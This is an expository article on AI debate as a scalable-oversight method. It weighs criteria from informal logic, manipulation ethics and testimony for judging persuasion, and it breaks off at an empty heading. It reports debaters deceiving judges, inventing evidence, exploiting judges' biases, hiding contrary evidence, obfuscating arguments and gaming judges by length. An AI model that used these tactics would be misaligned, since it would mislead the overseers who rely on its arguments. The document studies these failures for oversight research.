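# Legitimate and illegitimate persuasion of the judge in AI debate: criteria from argumentation theory, ethics and epistemology

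## AI debate and the judge's change of mind

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems that know more than the people training them.

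The need for AI debate comes from how developers train language models. People or other models grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high grades. This works only as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. If graders miss flaws, the model might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed, according to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

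In a debate, the judge only has to recognise a flaw that a well-informed opponent has pointed out, which is easier than finding it alone. But the judge also has to listen to advocates, who can change the judge's mind with good reasons or by other means.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues started by distinguishing tasks by whether a person can perform or judge them. A model can learn by imitation the tasks that a person can perform. A person can judge some tasks without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to notice. A second system can point out those flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until the person can decide.

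In the proposed game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been told, for example, to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Neither agent is assigned a falsehood to defend, and both may give the same answer.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the process with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion changes at each step, and the debate is decided by the opinion the judge holds once neither agent has an argument left that would change it. The debate never covers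 beaches, prices or Hawaii. It follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and if both agents have chosen their strongest moves, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes (1) or no (0). On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute, the class P. If one AI system may submit a supporting statement x, H can settle any question whose answer has a quickly checkable proof, the class NP. Add an opponent who may reply with y, and the first system wins on question q only if it has some x that survives every y:

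∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues presented these results only as analogies. An important gap in the analogy here is that debaters cannot flatter, tire or impress H, as they could a human judge.

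"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats whether this is true in a particular setting as an empirical question, and expresses the hope that, if it is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. It also lists reasons to worry, including belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

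Later work has qualified the premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with an error that the honest debater cannot efficiently find and so cannot show to the judge. It also reports Irving and Amanda Askell's 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges who have a minimum level of ability.

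### Who speaks and what the judge sees

Experimenters usually create the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge by hiding something from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater had to defend a wrong answer. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted exact quotes so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge gave a credence (how probable each answer seemed) before the debate and after each round, could question the debaters, and chose when to stop. By then the debaters had revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, and the judge had to rely on their claims about the rest.

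In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar protocol with AI debaters, three fixed rounds and an automatic tool that marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Debating models often reason privately before they speak, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning, so the judge must rely on the transcript alone.

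Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model with people's ratings, and they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. With no opponent, the judge has to draw out any damaging evidence alone. Critics object that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not have chosen is artificially weak, so some researchers prefer open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made human judges more accurate and consultancy did not.

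In critique, a model writes objections to an answer that it or another model produced. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a version close to debate, in which a proposer argues for its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a judge rules on the solution. Because the critic is free to agree, the fact that it disagrees can be somewhat informative, unlike the disagreement of a debater told to oppose.

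### What the verdict is for

Sometimes the verdict is a decision to accept or reject a piece of work, and the arguments help a person make it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model called CriticGPT wrote reviews of computer code, and people working with it produced more thorough critiques than people working alone.

The judge's verdict can also serve as a training reward, which shapes the model's later answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If a share r of the votes favoured the generator, the generator received r and the critic 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct,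 regardless of how good the reasoning was. After this training, the generator was less prone to exploit the judge's mistakes than one trained without a critic.

Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict them and using that model to judge most debates. The model could then learn a weakness of the human judges and reproduce it in debates that no person reads.

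### Right verdicts and good routes

In an invented case, a judge has to decide whether a steel bracket meets its rated load. The answer depends on a long engineering report that the judge has neither the time nor the training to read. At first, the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the bracket meets the load. Two AI debaters who have read the report then argue, one for the bracket and one against. By the end, the judge puts the chance at 90% and approves the bracket.

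Michael and colleagues scored a debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to its answer. By that rule, the debater for the bracket would score −1.32 if the judge stayed at 40% and scores −0.15 at 90%. Nothing in the score depends on how the judge got there. The same 50-point move could have happened in any of these ways:

| Verdict | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
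| Right | Good | The bracket holds. Its defender quotes the load tests. The opponent objects that the tests used a different alloy, a quote from the materials certificate answers the objection, and the judge moves. |
| Right | Bad | The bracket holds. The judge moves because its defender wrote in confident engineering jargon and the opponent sounded unsure. |
| Wrong | Good | The bracket will fail. The judge moves on the same quoted tests and certificate, but the laboratory's load gauge was faulty and nothing in the report reveals it. |
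| Wrong | Bad | The bracket will fail. Its defender describes a second round of tests that the report does not contain, and neither the opponent nor the judge asks for the quote. |

It is easy to find real debates in which the judge reached a verdict by a bad route. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the roughly two dozen human debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, often assigning several causes to one debate. In 38% of these debates the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in 8%. In the failed consultancies, the most common cause, at 52%, was evidence that the judge failed to extract. They tagged only the failures, so these figures leave out any judge who stopped after one round and happened to be right.

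In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observed that research on oversight has mostly scored whether the judge accepts or rejects a solution correctly, and has paid far less attention to whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the real flaw. Faulty reasoning is hard to detect when the conclusion is correct. On a set of arguments of this kind about computer programs, the best AI model they tested identified the fault 40% of the time and the human baseline was 26%, compared with 77% and 60% on their main set of arguments about the same kind of program. Some of the drop may reflect disagreement among the experts about what the fault was.

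Someone who needs only one decision loses nothing if illegitimate persuasion leads the judge to the right answer. An overseer has more reason to care how the judge was persuaded, because the same judge and debaters will go on to other questions, and either side can use tactics such as jargon. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side of debates about detective stories to exploit judges' biases, leaving the evidence in the story unchanged. Human verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, and the manipulation helped both right and wrong answers. The study kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

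Plain deference to the model can also lead a judge to the right verdict, but it fails when the model is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants had done best when they talked to the model least. Part of the gain probably came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This policy yields many right verdicts but no oversight, since the person accepts every error they could not have spotted themselves. In a new experiment by the same team, people spent about 20 minutes researching each of the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

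If the verdict is a training reward, winning over the judge by a bad route also teaches the model the wrong skill. Suppose the bracket's defender is right but wins by using jargon. The reward goes to the correct side, but it reinforces everything in the winning speech, including the jargon, and the same model may later defend a bad bracket. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that a false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward that a good answer had earned. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*) rewarded models only for shifting a listener's belief and found that the models invented several times as much evidence as before.

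A more basic reason to look at the route is that overseers have no reference answers in the situations for which people want debate. Kenton and colleagues could count right and wrong verdicts because their mathematics problems came with such answers. As they note, anyone who had them in practice would train on them directly and would not need a judge. The overseer of the bracket decision can inspect the transcript but does not know the truth about the bracket, and so cannot tell which row of the table describes the decision.

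### Two meanings of "legitimate"

Calling the judge's change of mind legitimate can mean that it is epistemically good, because what the judge heard supports a credence of 90%, or that it is morally permissible, because the debater treated the judge with respect. A change of mind can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Suppose the bracket's defender makes an honest mistake in calculating the safety margin but shows all the working, and the judge accepts it unchecked. Nobody has wronged the judge, but the belief is poorly supported. Or suppose the defender shames the judge into reading the quoted test results properly by hinting that a competent engineer would already have done so. The belief may end up well supported, but the judge still has grounds for complaint. When the judge is an AI model, the epistemic sense still applies, but it is unclear whether the moral one does.

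Three literatures supply criteria for legitimate persuasion. The first, informal logic, studies arguments as people actually make them and assesses whether they give good reason for their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* traces these concerns back to Greek, Indian, Chinese, medieval Latin and Islamicate traditions. *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense* (Šuster, 2018) defends the standard test, which requires the premises to be acceptable, relevant and together sufficient. For the bracket, that means asking whether the quoted load tests, assuming they took place, are enough to show that this bracket will hold.

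The ethics of persuasion concerns how one party may influence another. Writers in this field typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes, but they disagree about what defines it. Cohen (2025) holds in *An Elusive Concept* that a theory of manipulation has to explain both what the word means and what moral status manipulation has. Here, the question is whether the bracket's defender gave the judge reasons to weigh or bypassed the judge's ability to weigh them.

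The epistemology of testimony concerns when a person may believe something because someone else has said it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify and failed when the judge merely summarised them as testimony. However, their judges could see the problem and the proposed answer. The judge of the bracket can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the report, but if the defender adds that nothing in the remaining pages counts against the bracket, the judge must either trust that claim or disregard it.

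## What makes a criterion checkable

Some criteria of good persuasion are easier for a judge to apply than others. The judge can apply "quote accurately" by comparing a quotation with its source. "Argue in good faith" may matter as much, but it is unclear how the judge would find out whether a debater had done so.

A check is a procedure that a judge or third party can carry out on a debate and that has a known or measurable chance of exposing a violation. Attentively reading a transcript therefore counts as a check only once someone has found out how often attentive readers catch the fault in question.

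A check can err in two ways. In a false pass, it misses a violation, and in a false alarm, it rejects a sound argument. Either rate means little without the other, because a judge can avoid all false passes by rejecting every argument, or all false alarms by accepting every argument. In the bracket case, a false pass can put a weak part into a machine, while a false alarm makes the judge discard a good argument and perhaps reach the wrong verdict.

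### What a checker can examine

The transcript is the easiest material to examine. It shows whether a debater contradicted an earlier statement or ignored a question, but not what the debater left out. For example, the strategy notes from the experiment by Michael and colleagues include the tip that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence on the other side can reply that the text contains none.

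A checker with access to the source material can confirm quotations and search for omissions. The judge often cannot do this, so software or a third party has to do it.

A checker can also examine the judge's responses, such as the credence after each round and the questions asked. These show when the judge's view changed, but if the bracket's defender quoted a load test and used confident jargon in the same speech, they do not show which of the two changed it. An experimenter can separate such causes by comparing the outcomes of many debates in which the jargon varies and the load test stays the same.

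Finally, there are the debater's aims. People dispute whether an AI system has intentions in the human sense, but it does have instructions, a training reward and often private reasoning, none of which the judge normally sees.

### Four grades of checkability

Some criteria are mechanical, meaning that software or a person following a fixed rule can apply them. For example, the quotation check used by Khan and colleagues removes punctuation and capitalization from both the quotation and the story, then looks for an exact match. Anyone who reads the rule can work out where it will err. If the engineering report has "No, cracks were found" and a debater quotes "No cracks were found", the quotation passes. The software also ignores any quotation that the debater has not marked as one.

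Other criteria can be checked by trained annotators, who apply them separately so that researchers can measure how far they agree, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, had two experts mark 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts. The work took about 380 person-hours, including discussions after each round to correct plain mistakes. Even so, agreement was only 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on their type. It was 0.71 for slogans but 0.34 for cherry picking, perhaps because readers cannot recognise cherry picking without knowing what other evidence was available. Ramponi and colleagues regard much of the remaining disagreement as reasonable differences of interpretation, which more training would not remove.

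Agreement also depends on who is judging. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators following the same guidelines looked for arguments with an unstated part. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, depending mainly on which annotators did the work.

High raw agreement between judges can mislead when violations are rare. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models to defend their answers to moral dilemmas against critical questions, the standard tests for the argument scheme, or pattern of argument, each model had used. Two AI judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. But only 18% of the scores were failures, and two judges who assigned failures at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. On the two models that failed about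 half the time, the judges disagreed in roughly 30% of cases, although a formatting fault explains some of the disagreement for one of those models.

Judges who agree may also share a bias. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that cues about a comment's source biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements.

Other criteria concern what moved the judge, and they can be tested only by experiments over many debates because nobody can tell this from a single one. An experimenter can run a presentation-swap test, showing comparable judges the same content in a different style or order to see whether the verdict changes. Similarly, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people were worse at detecting fallacies when an AI had framed the arguments emotionally. A person reading one such argument could see that it was emotional, but not that the framing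 had made readers worse at detecting fallacies.

Experiments are expensive because they need many verdicts. By the usual statistical conventions, an experimenter needs nearly 400 in each group to detect reliably that a change of style moves approvals from 50% to 60%. AI judges are cheaper but do not behave like people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitating particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. AI judges also differ from one another. In one condition tested by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An experiment's result therefore applies mainly to the kind of judge it tested.

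The remaining criteria cannot be checked from the debate. Two debaters could produce the same words, one to inform the judge and the other to win by any means, and nothing in the transcript, the source or the judge's responses would distinguish them. Aims do sometimes leave traces. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers instructed some models to manipulate people. Human ratings of how far a model was pursuing a hidden incentive averaged 4.5 out of 5 in those conversations and 1.4 in the controls. But the rated sample was small, and a more skilful manipulator's conversations might look the same as the controls.

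A criterion's grade depends on what the checker is allowed to see. Someone who has only the transcript cannot observe whether the bracket's defender left out a failed load test. An engineer with the report can use trained judgement to decide. If the report lists every test in a table, software can check for the omission.

### Accepting a claim on passed checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when passing checks justifies accepting an AI system's claim. They drew on interactive proofs from complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their setting, one AI system answers a human reviewer, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, but the same reasoning applies to a debater's claim.

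Their main example is an AI system that proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The review has four steps:

1. The claim and the records behind it stay fixed. Before the dialogue starts, the reviewer writes out every requirement the schedule must meet, so the system's answers cannot affect what there is to check. If the system revises the schedule, a new review begins.
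2. In each round, the reviewer draws a requirement at random and asks the system for the relevant details. Suppose the draw is that a speaker called Lee must not have two sessions at once. The system points to Lee's sessions, and the reviewer compares the times with the original records. A keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45 fail the check, whatever the system says about them.
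3. A passed check adds evidence for the claim. The first failed check ends the review, and the reviewer rejects the claim.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the reviewer rejects it, which means only that the claim has not earned acceptance.

How much evidence a pass adds depends on how easily a false claim could have passed. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. With J requirements and one random draw, q is 1 − 1/J, because at least one requirement must fail if the claim is false. Let c be a lower limit on the chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

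q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the reviewer will tolerate a probability δ of accepting a false claim, the threshold is 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5%. The score is not the probability that the claim is true.

Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees. The first is that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how a dishonest system adapts its answers. When the claim is false, each check either multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or reduces it to zero. The evidence therefore cannot grow on average, so if it starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

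The second guarantee sets a minimum probability that the reviewer accepts a true claim. This minimum is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the reviewer then checks correctly. This guarantee does require a cooperative system and enough rounds to reach the threshold.

A request for clarification adds no evidence. Suppose the reviewer asks why Lee's panel is in the morning. A system with a sound schedule can give a good explanation, but so can a system whose schedule has a conflict. The answer has no known chance of exposing the conflict, so q is 1 and the evidence does not change, although the question has used up a round. By this measure, a debater who answers every question fluently has added no evidence unless some of the questions could have exposed a false claim.

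Clarification can still show the reviewer where to look. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the reviewer mix questions prompted by the dialogue with random draws, but they credit each passed check only for the chance that it was a random draw. With 100 requirements, a reviewer who checks correctly 90% of the time and a δ of 5%, acceptance takes 332 passed checks if every round is a random draw and 1,663 if only a fifth of them are.

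The simulations used a second AI model as the reviewer instead of human judges, and it questioned the first model freely rather than following the prescribed checks. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, the reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing. On a harder set of questions, without those instructions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones, so surviving free questioning there did not indicate that an answer was right. How reliably people would carry out the prescribed checks remains unmeasured.

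### How many checks it takes

Suppose the claim that the bracket is safe depends on 20 requirements, and the bracket fails one of them. Each check tests one requirement chosen at random, with repeats allowed, so it has a 95% chance of missing the failed one. The chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks.

Now suppose the bracket is sound, but the judge wrongly fails a sound item 2% of the time. The claim has to survive all 59 checks, and 0.98⁵⁹ is about 0.30. The judge would reject seven good brackets out of ten. (If the same 2% slip can also let a broken requirement through, the formula for q̄ raises the number of checks to 60.)

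Checking works much better if a false claim breaks many requirements. If it breaks half of them, five checks are enough, and a true claim survives all five about 90% of the time. The table uses the same 5% target and 2% false-alarm rate.

| Share of requirements that a false claim breaks | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 30% |
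| 1 in 10 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |

Fresh random draws are useful when a list is too long to check in full, but they are a poor method for a list as short as 20 items. A judge who checked every item once would miss the broken requirement only if they made a mistake on that item, and a true claim would pass 67% of the time.

The judge could also recheck any item that fails and reject the claim only if the item fails both times. If errors in the two checks are independent, 61 draws keep the chance of passing a false claim under 5%, and a true claim passes about 98% of the time. The second check doesn't help if the judge misreads the item the same way both times.

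Another remedy is to change the argument. In the protocol proposed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Her opponent, Bob, can either debate one of them further or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in individual sub-claims, in which case she loses. Alice therefore has to offer arguments that would survive a few mistakes. If such an argument reaches a false conclusion, many of its parts must be wrong, which moves the judge towards the bottom of the table. But some true claims depend on a single item, as when one bad weld is enough to make a bracket fail, however many other requirements it meets.

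### Measuring errors where no bound exists

The schedule review has a false-pass bound because someone can list everything that must hold. Most criteria of good persuasion have no such list. Nobody can derive from the structure of a debate how often a careful reader will notice an irrelevant premise or a misleading emphasis, and some arguments have a flaw that nobody can locate. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates on debates in which they have planted violations at known locations. Recchia and colleagues argued for annotated errors of this kind in *FindTheFlaws*, but studies of peer review and fallacy detection show the difficulties best.

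In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each of the 12 AI reviewing systems also read a clean copy of every paper it reviewed. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Requiring a check worked better than making it optional. On astrophysics citations, a system that had to open the cited papers caught 47% of the errors, while a coding agent that could have opened them but never did caught 27%.

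Their measurement of false alarms shows how easily such a figure can mislead. They reported the share of a system's objections that were clearly false, which was 30% for objections to mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. More detailed instructions cut one model's false objections in machine learning from 12 to 9, but the share that were false rose from 9% to 13% because the model raised far fewer objections in total. The calculation for the bracket instead needs the share of sound items that the judge wrongly fails.

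Omissions are especially hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Pooling the systems lowers the false-pass rate, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling probably increases. It is also not known how closely planted errors resemble those authors make.

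A test of false alarms also needs sound arguments that resemble fallacies. In Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, a trained fallacy detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of the non-fallacious arguments in a standard collection. The researchers also wrote sound arguments that followed the same schemes as the fallacies, such as citing a climatologist on climate where the fallacy cites a talk-show host. The detector flagged 58.9% of these. Annotators found only three such arguments among 183 items labelled as free of fallacies in existing collections. Honest debaters will often appeal to real experts, so a check that looked safe on the standard collection could wrongly flag many of their best arguments.

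To show with 95% confidence that a check's false-pass rate is below 5%, researchers must plant 59 violations and the check must catch them all, by the same arithmetic as for the bracket. The result is still only an average over the violations they thought to plant. Zhang and colleagues need a limit that holds against any strategy the AI system might adopt, and they note that an average success rate is not evidence of such a limit. The gap between the average and the worst case widens if the judge's verdict is used as a training reward, because debaters then learn to do whatever the judge lets through. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic quickly dominated by writing at length, which the judge favoured.

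## Whether the argument is good

By the standards of informal logic, a judge should change their mind only because of a good argument. The usual definition comes from Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair's 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, which required an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines premises as acceptable if they are true or otherwise reasonable to accept, relevant if they support the conclusion at all, and sufficient if they support it enough to justify accepting it.

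### Three ways for an argument to fail

Suppose the bracket's defender says that all five brackets in the load test held, but the report's table lists only four that did. This premise is unacceptable, because anyone with the report can refute it. If the defender says, correctly, that this bracket is lighter than the model it replaces, the premise is irrelevant, because a light bracket can break as easily as a heavy one. If the defender cites a real test in which one bracket held the load once at room temperature, but the machine runs hot, the premise is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient. Johnson and Blair matched these failures to the fallacies of problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion, as Hitchcock (2014) reports in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*.

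Trudy Govier's textbook uses a similar test, which *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) examines in detail. For Govier, a premise is relevant if its truth would count in favour of the conclusion. It is acceptable if, for example, it is common knowledge, a further good argument supports it, or a reliable witness or suitable authority vouches for it. Premises are unacceptable if they contradict one another, or if they are so vague that nobody could say what evidence would bear on them ("the bracket performed well in testing"). A premise is also unacceptable if only someone who already believed the conclusion would accept it.

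A checker can find contradictions and vague premises in the transcript, and software can compare a quoted figure with the report. Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is harder because it takes knowledge of the subject. A judge who cannot read an engineering report probably does not know how many load tests are enough.

### Why acceptability is weaker than truth

Govier's chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, written in 1985, distinguishes acceptability from acceptance. A premise is acceptable if the judge ought to accept it, whether or not the judge does. A judge who believes a sentence of engineering jargon because it sounds expert has accepted it, but it may still be unacceptable.

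A premise can also be acceptable but false, or true but unacceptable. If the laboratory's load gauge was faulty and nothing in the report reveals it, the judge has good reason to accept the quoted results even though they are wrong. In the other case, the defender may say truthfully that nothing in the unread pages counts against the bracket, but the judge has no grounds for accepting this except the defender's word.

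Allen argues that a theory of argument can use both standards. A good argument would need true premises, and an argument good relative to its audience would need premises that the audience is justified in believing. The argument from the faulty gauge meets only the second standard. A judge can apply only that standard, so even a judge who applies it perfectly will sometimes approve a bracket that fails. Blair has revised his view of the original test, and concludes in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the three criteria still have a place in evaluating arguments, but in much-modified roles.

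### Answering objections

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson later added that an arguer must also consider alternative positions and answer the objections they suggest. He regards the premises and conclusion as only the core of an argument.

This requirement suits debate well. In consultancy, the best-known objection to an argument can go unmentioned if the judge does not think to raise it. In debate, the opponent has a reason to raise it, and a checker can mark in the transcript which objections received a reply. In the bracket case, the materials certificate answered the objection about the alloy. Checking for a reply is nearly mechanical, but the checker still has to judge whether the reply was acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

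The check misses any objection that the opponent fails to raise. A debater could also exploit it by raising more objections than the other side has room to answer. This would be easy in a protocol like that of Michael and colleagues, which limits each turn to 750 characters.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

A judge who cannot tell directly whether premises are sufficient can still ask standard questions about them. An argument scheme is a common pattern of argument that gives some reason to accept its conclusion, though new information can defeat it. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a catalogue of 96 schemes in 2008. Each scheme usually comes with critical questions that test where arguments of that kind tend to fail.

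Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, examines the argument from expert opinion. Suppose the bracket's defender cites a metallurgist called Osei. The argument would go as follows:

1. Osei is an expert in metallurgy, and whether this bracket will hold is a question in metallurgy.
2. Osei asserts that the bracket will hold.
3. Therefore, the bracket will hold.

Walton gives six critical questions for this scheme. The last column of the table shows who has to supply evidence when someone asks each question, based on Walton's use of Carneades, a computer system for evaluating arguments.

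| Critical question | In the bracket debate | Who must supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is Osei as an expert? | Defender |
| Field | Does Osei work on metal failure or on something else, such as extraction? | Defender |
| Opinion | What did Osei write, and does it imply that this bracket will hold? | Defender |
| Trustworthiness | Is Osei personally reliable? | Opponent |
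| Consistency | Do other metallurgists agree? | Opponent |
| Backup evidence | Did Osei rely on tests? | Defender |

Dividing the burden of proof this way prevents two kinds of abuse. If asking a question always defeated an argument, the opponent could defeat any argument that cites an expert by asking whether the expert was honest. If the opponent always had to support a doubt with evidence, the defender could cite experts who had no evidence for their opinions. Under Walton's rules, the defender must produce Osei's evidence on request or the argument fails. But if the opponent asks whether Osei is honest, the defender can just say yes until the opponent offers a reason for doubt, such as a past lie.

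Each good answer makes the argument stronger, but the argument can still be defeated. Walton's main example is a Greek statue that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought for seven million dollars in 1985. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that the stone's surface had changed chemically in a way that he believed took centuries, and concluded that no forger could have made the statue. He was speaking within his field and had evidence. In the 1990s, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result removed Margolis's reason for ruling out a forgery, without showing that the statue was one. Philosophers call this undercutting an argument, as opposed to rebutting its conclusion.

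Walton adds that the verdict on the statue depends on the standard of proof. The expert evidence might be enough to show that the statue is more likely genuine than not, but not enough to meet a stricter standard. Whether an argument in a debate is "sufficient" also depends on the standard. The three criteria do not set one, so someone has to decide how strong the case for a bracket must be before the judge approves it.

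Walton also considers the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's objection that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, because studies have found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "an expert says so" and left out everything the critical questions test. This reply works only to the extent that the questions separate accurate experts from inaccurate ones, and Walton supports them with examples instead of measurements.

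The questions also have a more modest use, whether or not Mizrahi's argument can be answered. Walton observes that people give experts too much credit and feel presumptuous when challenging them. If a protocol requires someone to ask the same six questions of every cited expert, the questions get asked even if the judge does not feel entitled to ask them.

### Fallacies and false alarms

Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, alongside personal attacks, slippery slopes and appeals to pity. Schemes offer a more precise account, in which many fallacies are legitimate schemes used when one of their critical questions has no good answer. Citing Osei is reasonable if Osei works on metal failure but fallacious if Osei works on extraction. Walton also counts it as a fallacy to treat an expert's word as beyond question. The account does not cover fallacies that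 are mistakes wherever they occur, such as using a word in two senses.

A checker who works from a list of fallacy names will reject many reasonable arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Danish television debate about separating church and state, in which a speaker told viewers to ignore an opponent because the opponent wanted the separation for his own sake. This matches the textbook description of a personal attack, but a conflict of interest is a legitimate reason for doubt. Churchill's warning that the Munich Agreement would encourage further German aggression has the form of a slippery slope, but many people think it was right. The trained detector that Singh and colleagues tested also mistook sound arguments for fallacies when the two shared an argument scheme.

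According to Govier, whether a personal attack is reasonable depends largely on whether the audience has to rely on the arguer's word. Suppose the bracket's opponent points out that the defender has already misquoted the report twice. That is a reason to doubt what the defender says about pages the judge cannot see, but not a third quotation that the software has verified. A judge using a list of fallacy names would treat both uses of the remark alike. Critical questions can distinguish them, but they take more work, because someone has to identify the scheme, ask the questions and assess the answers.

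### Testing models with critical questions

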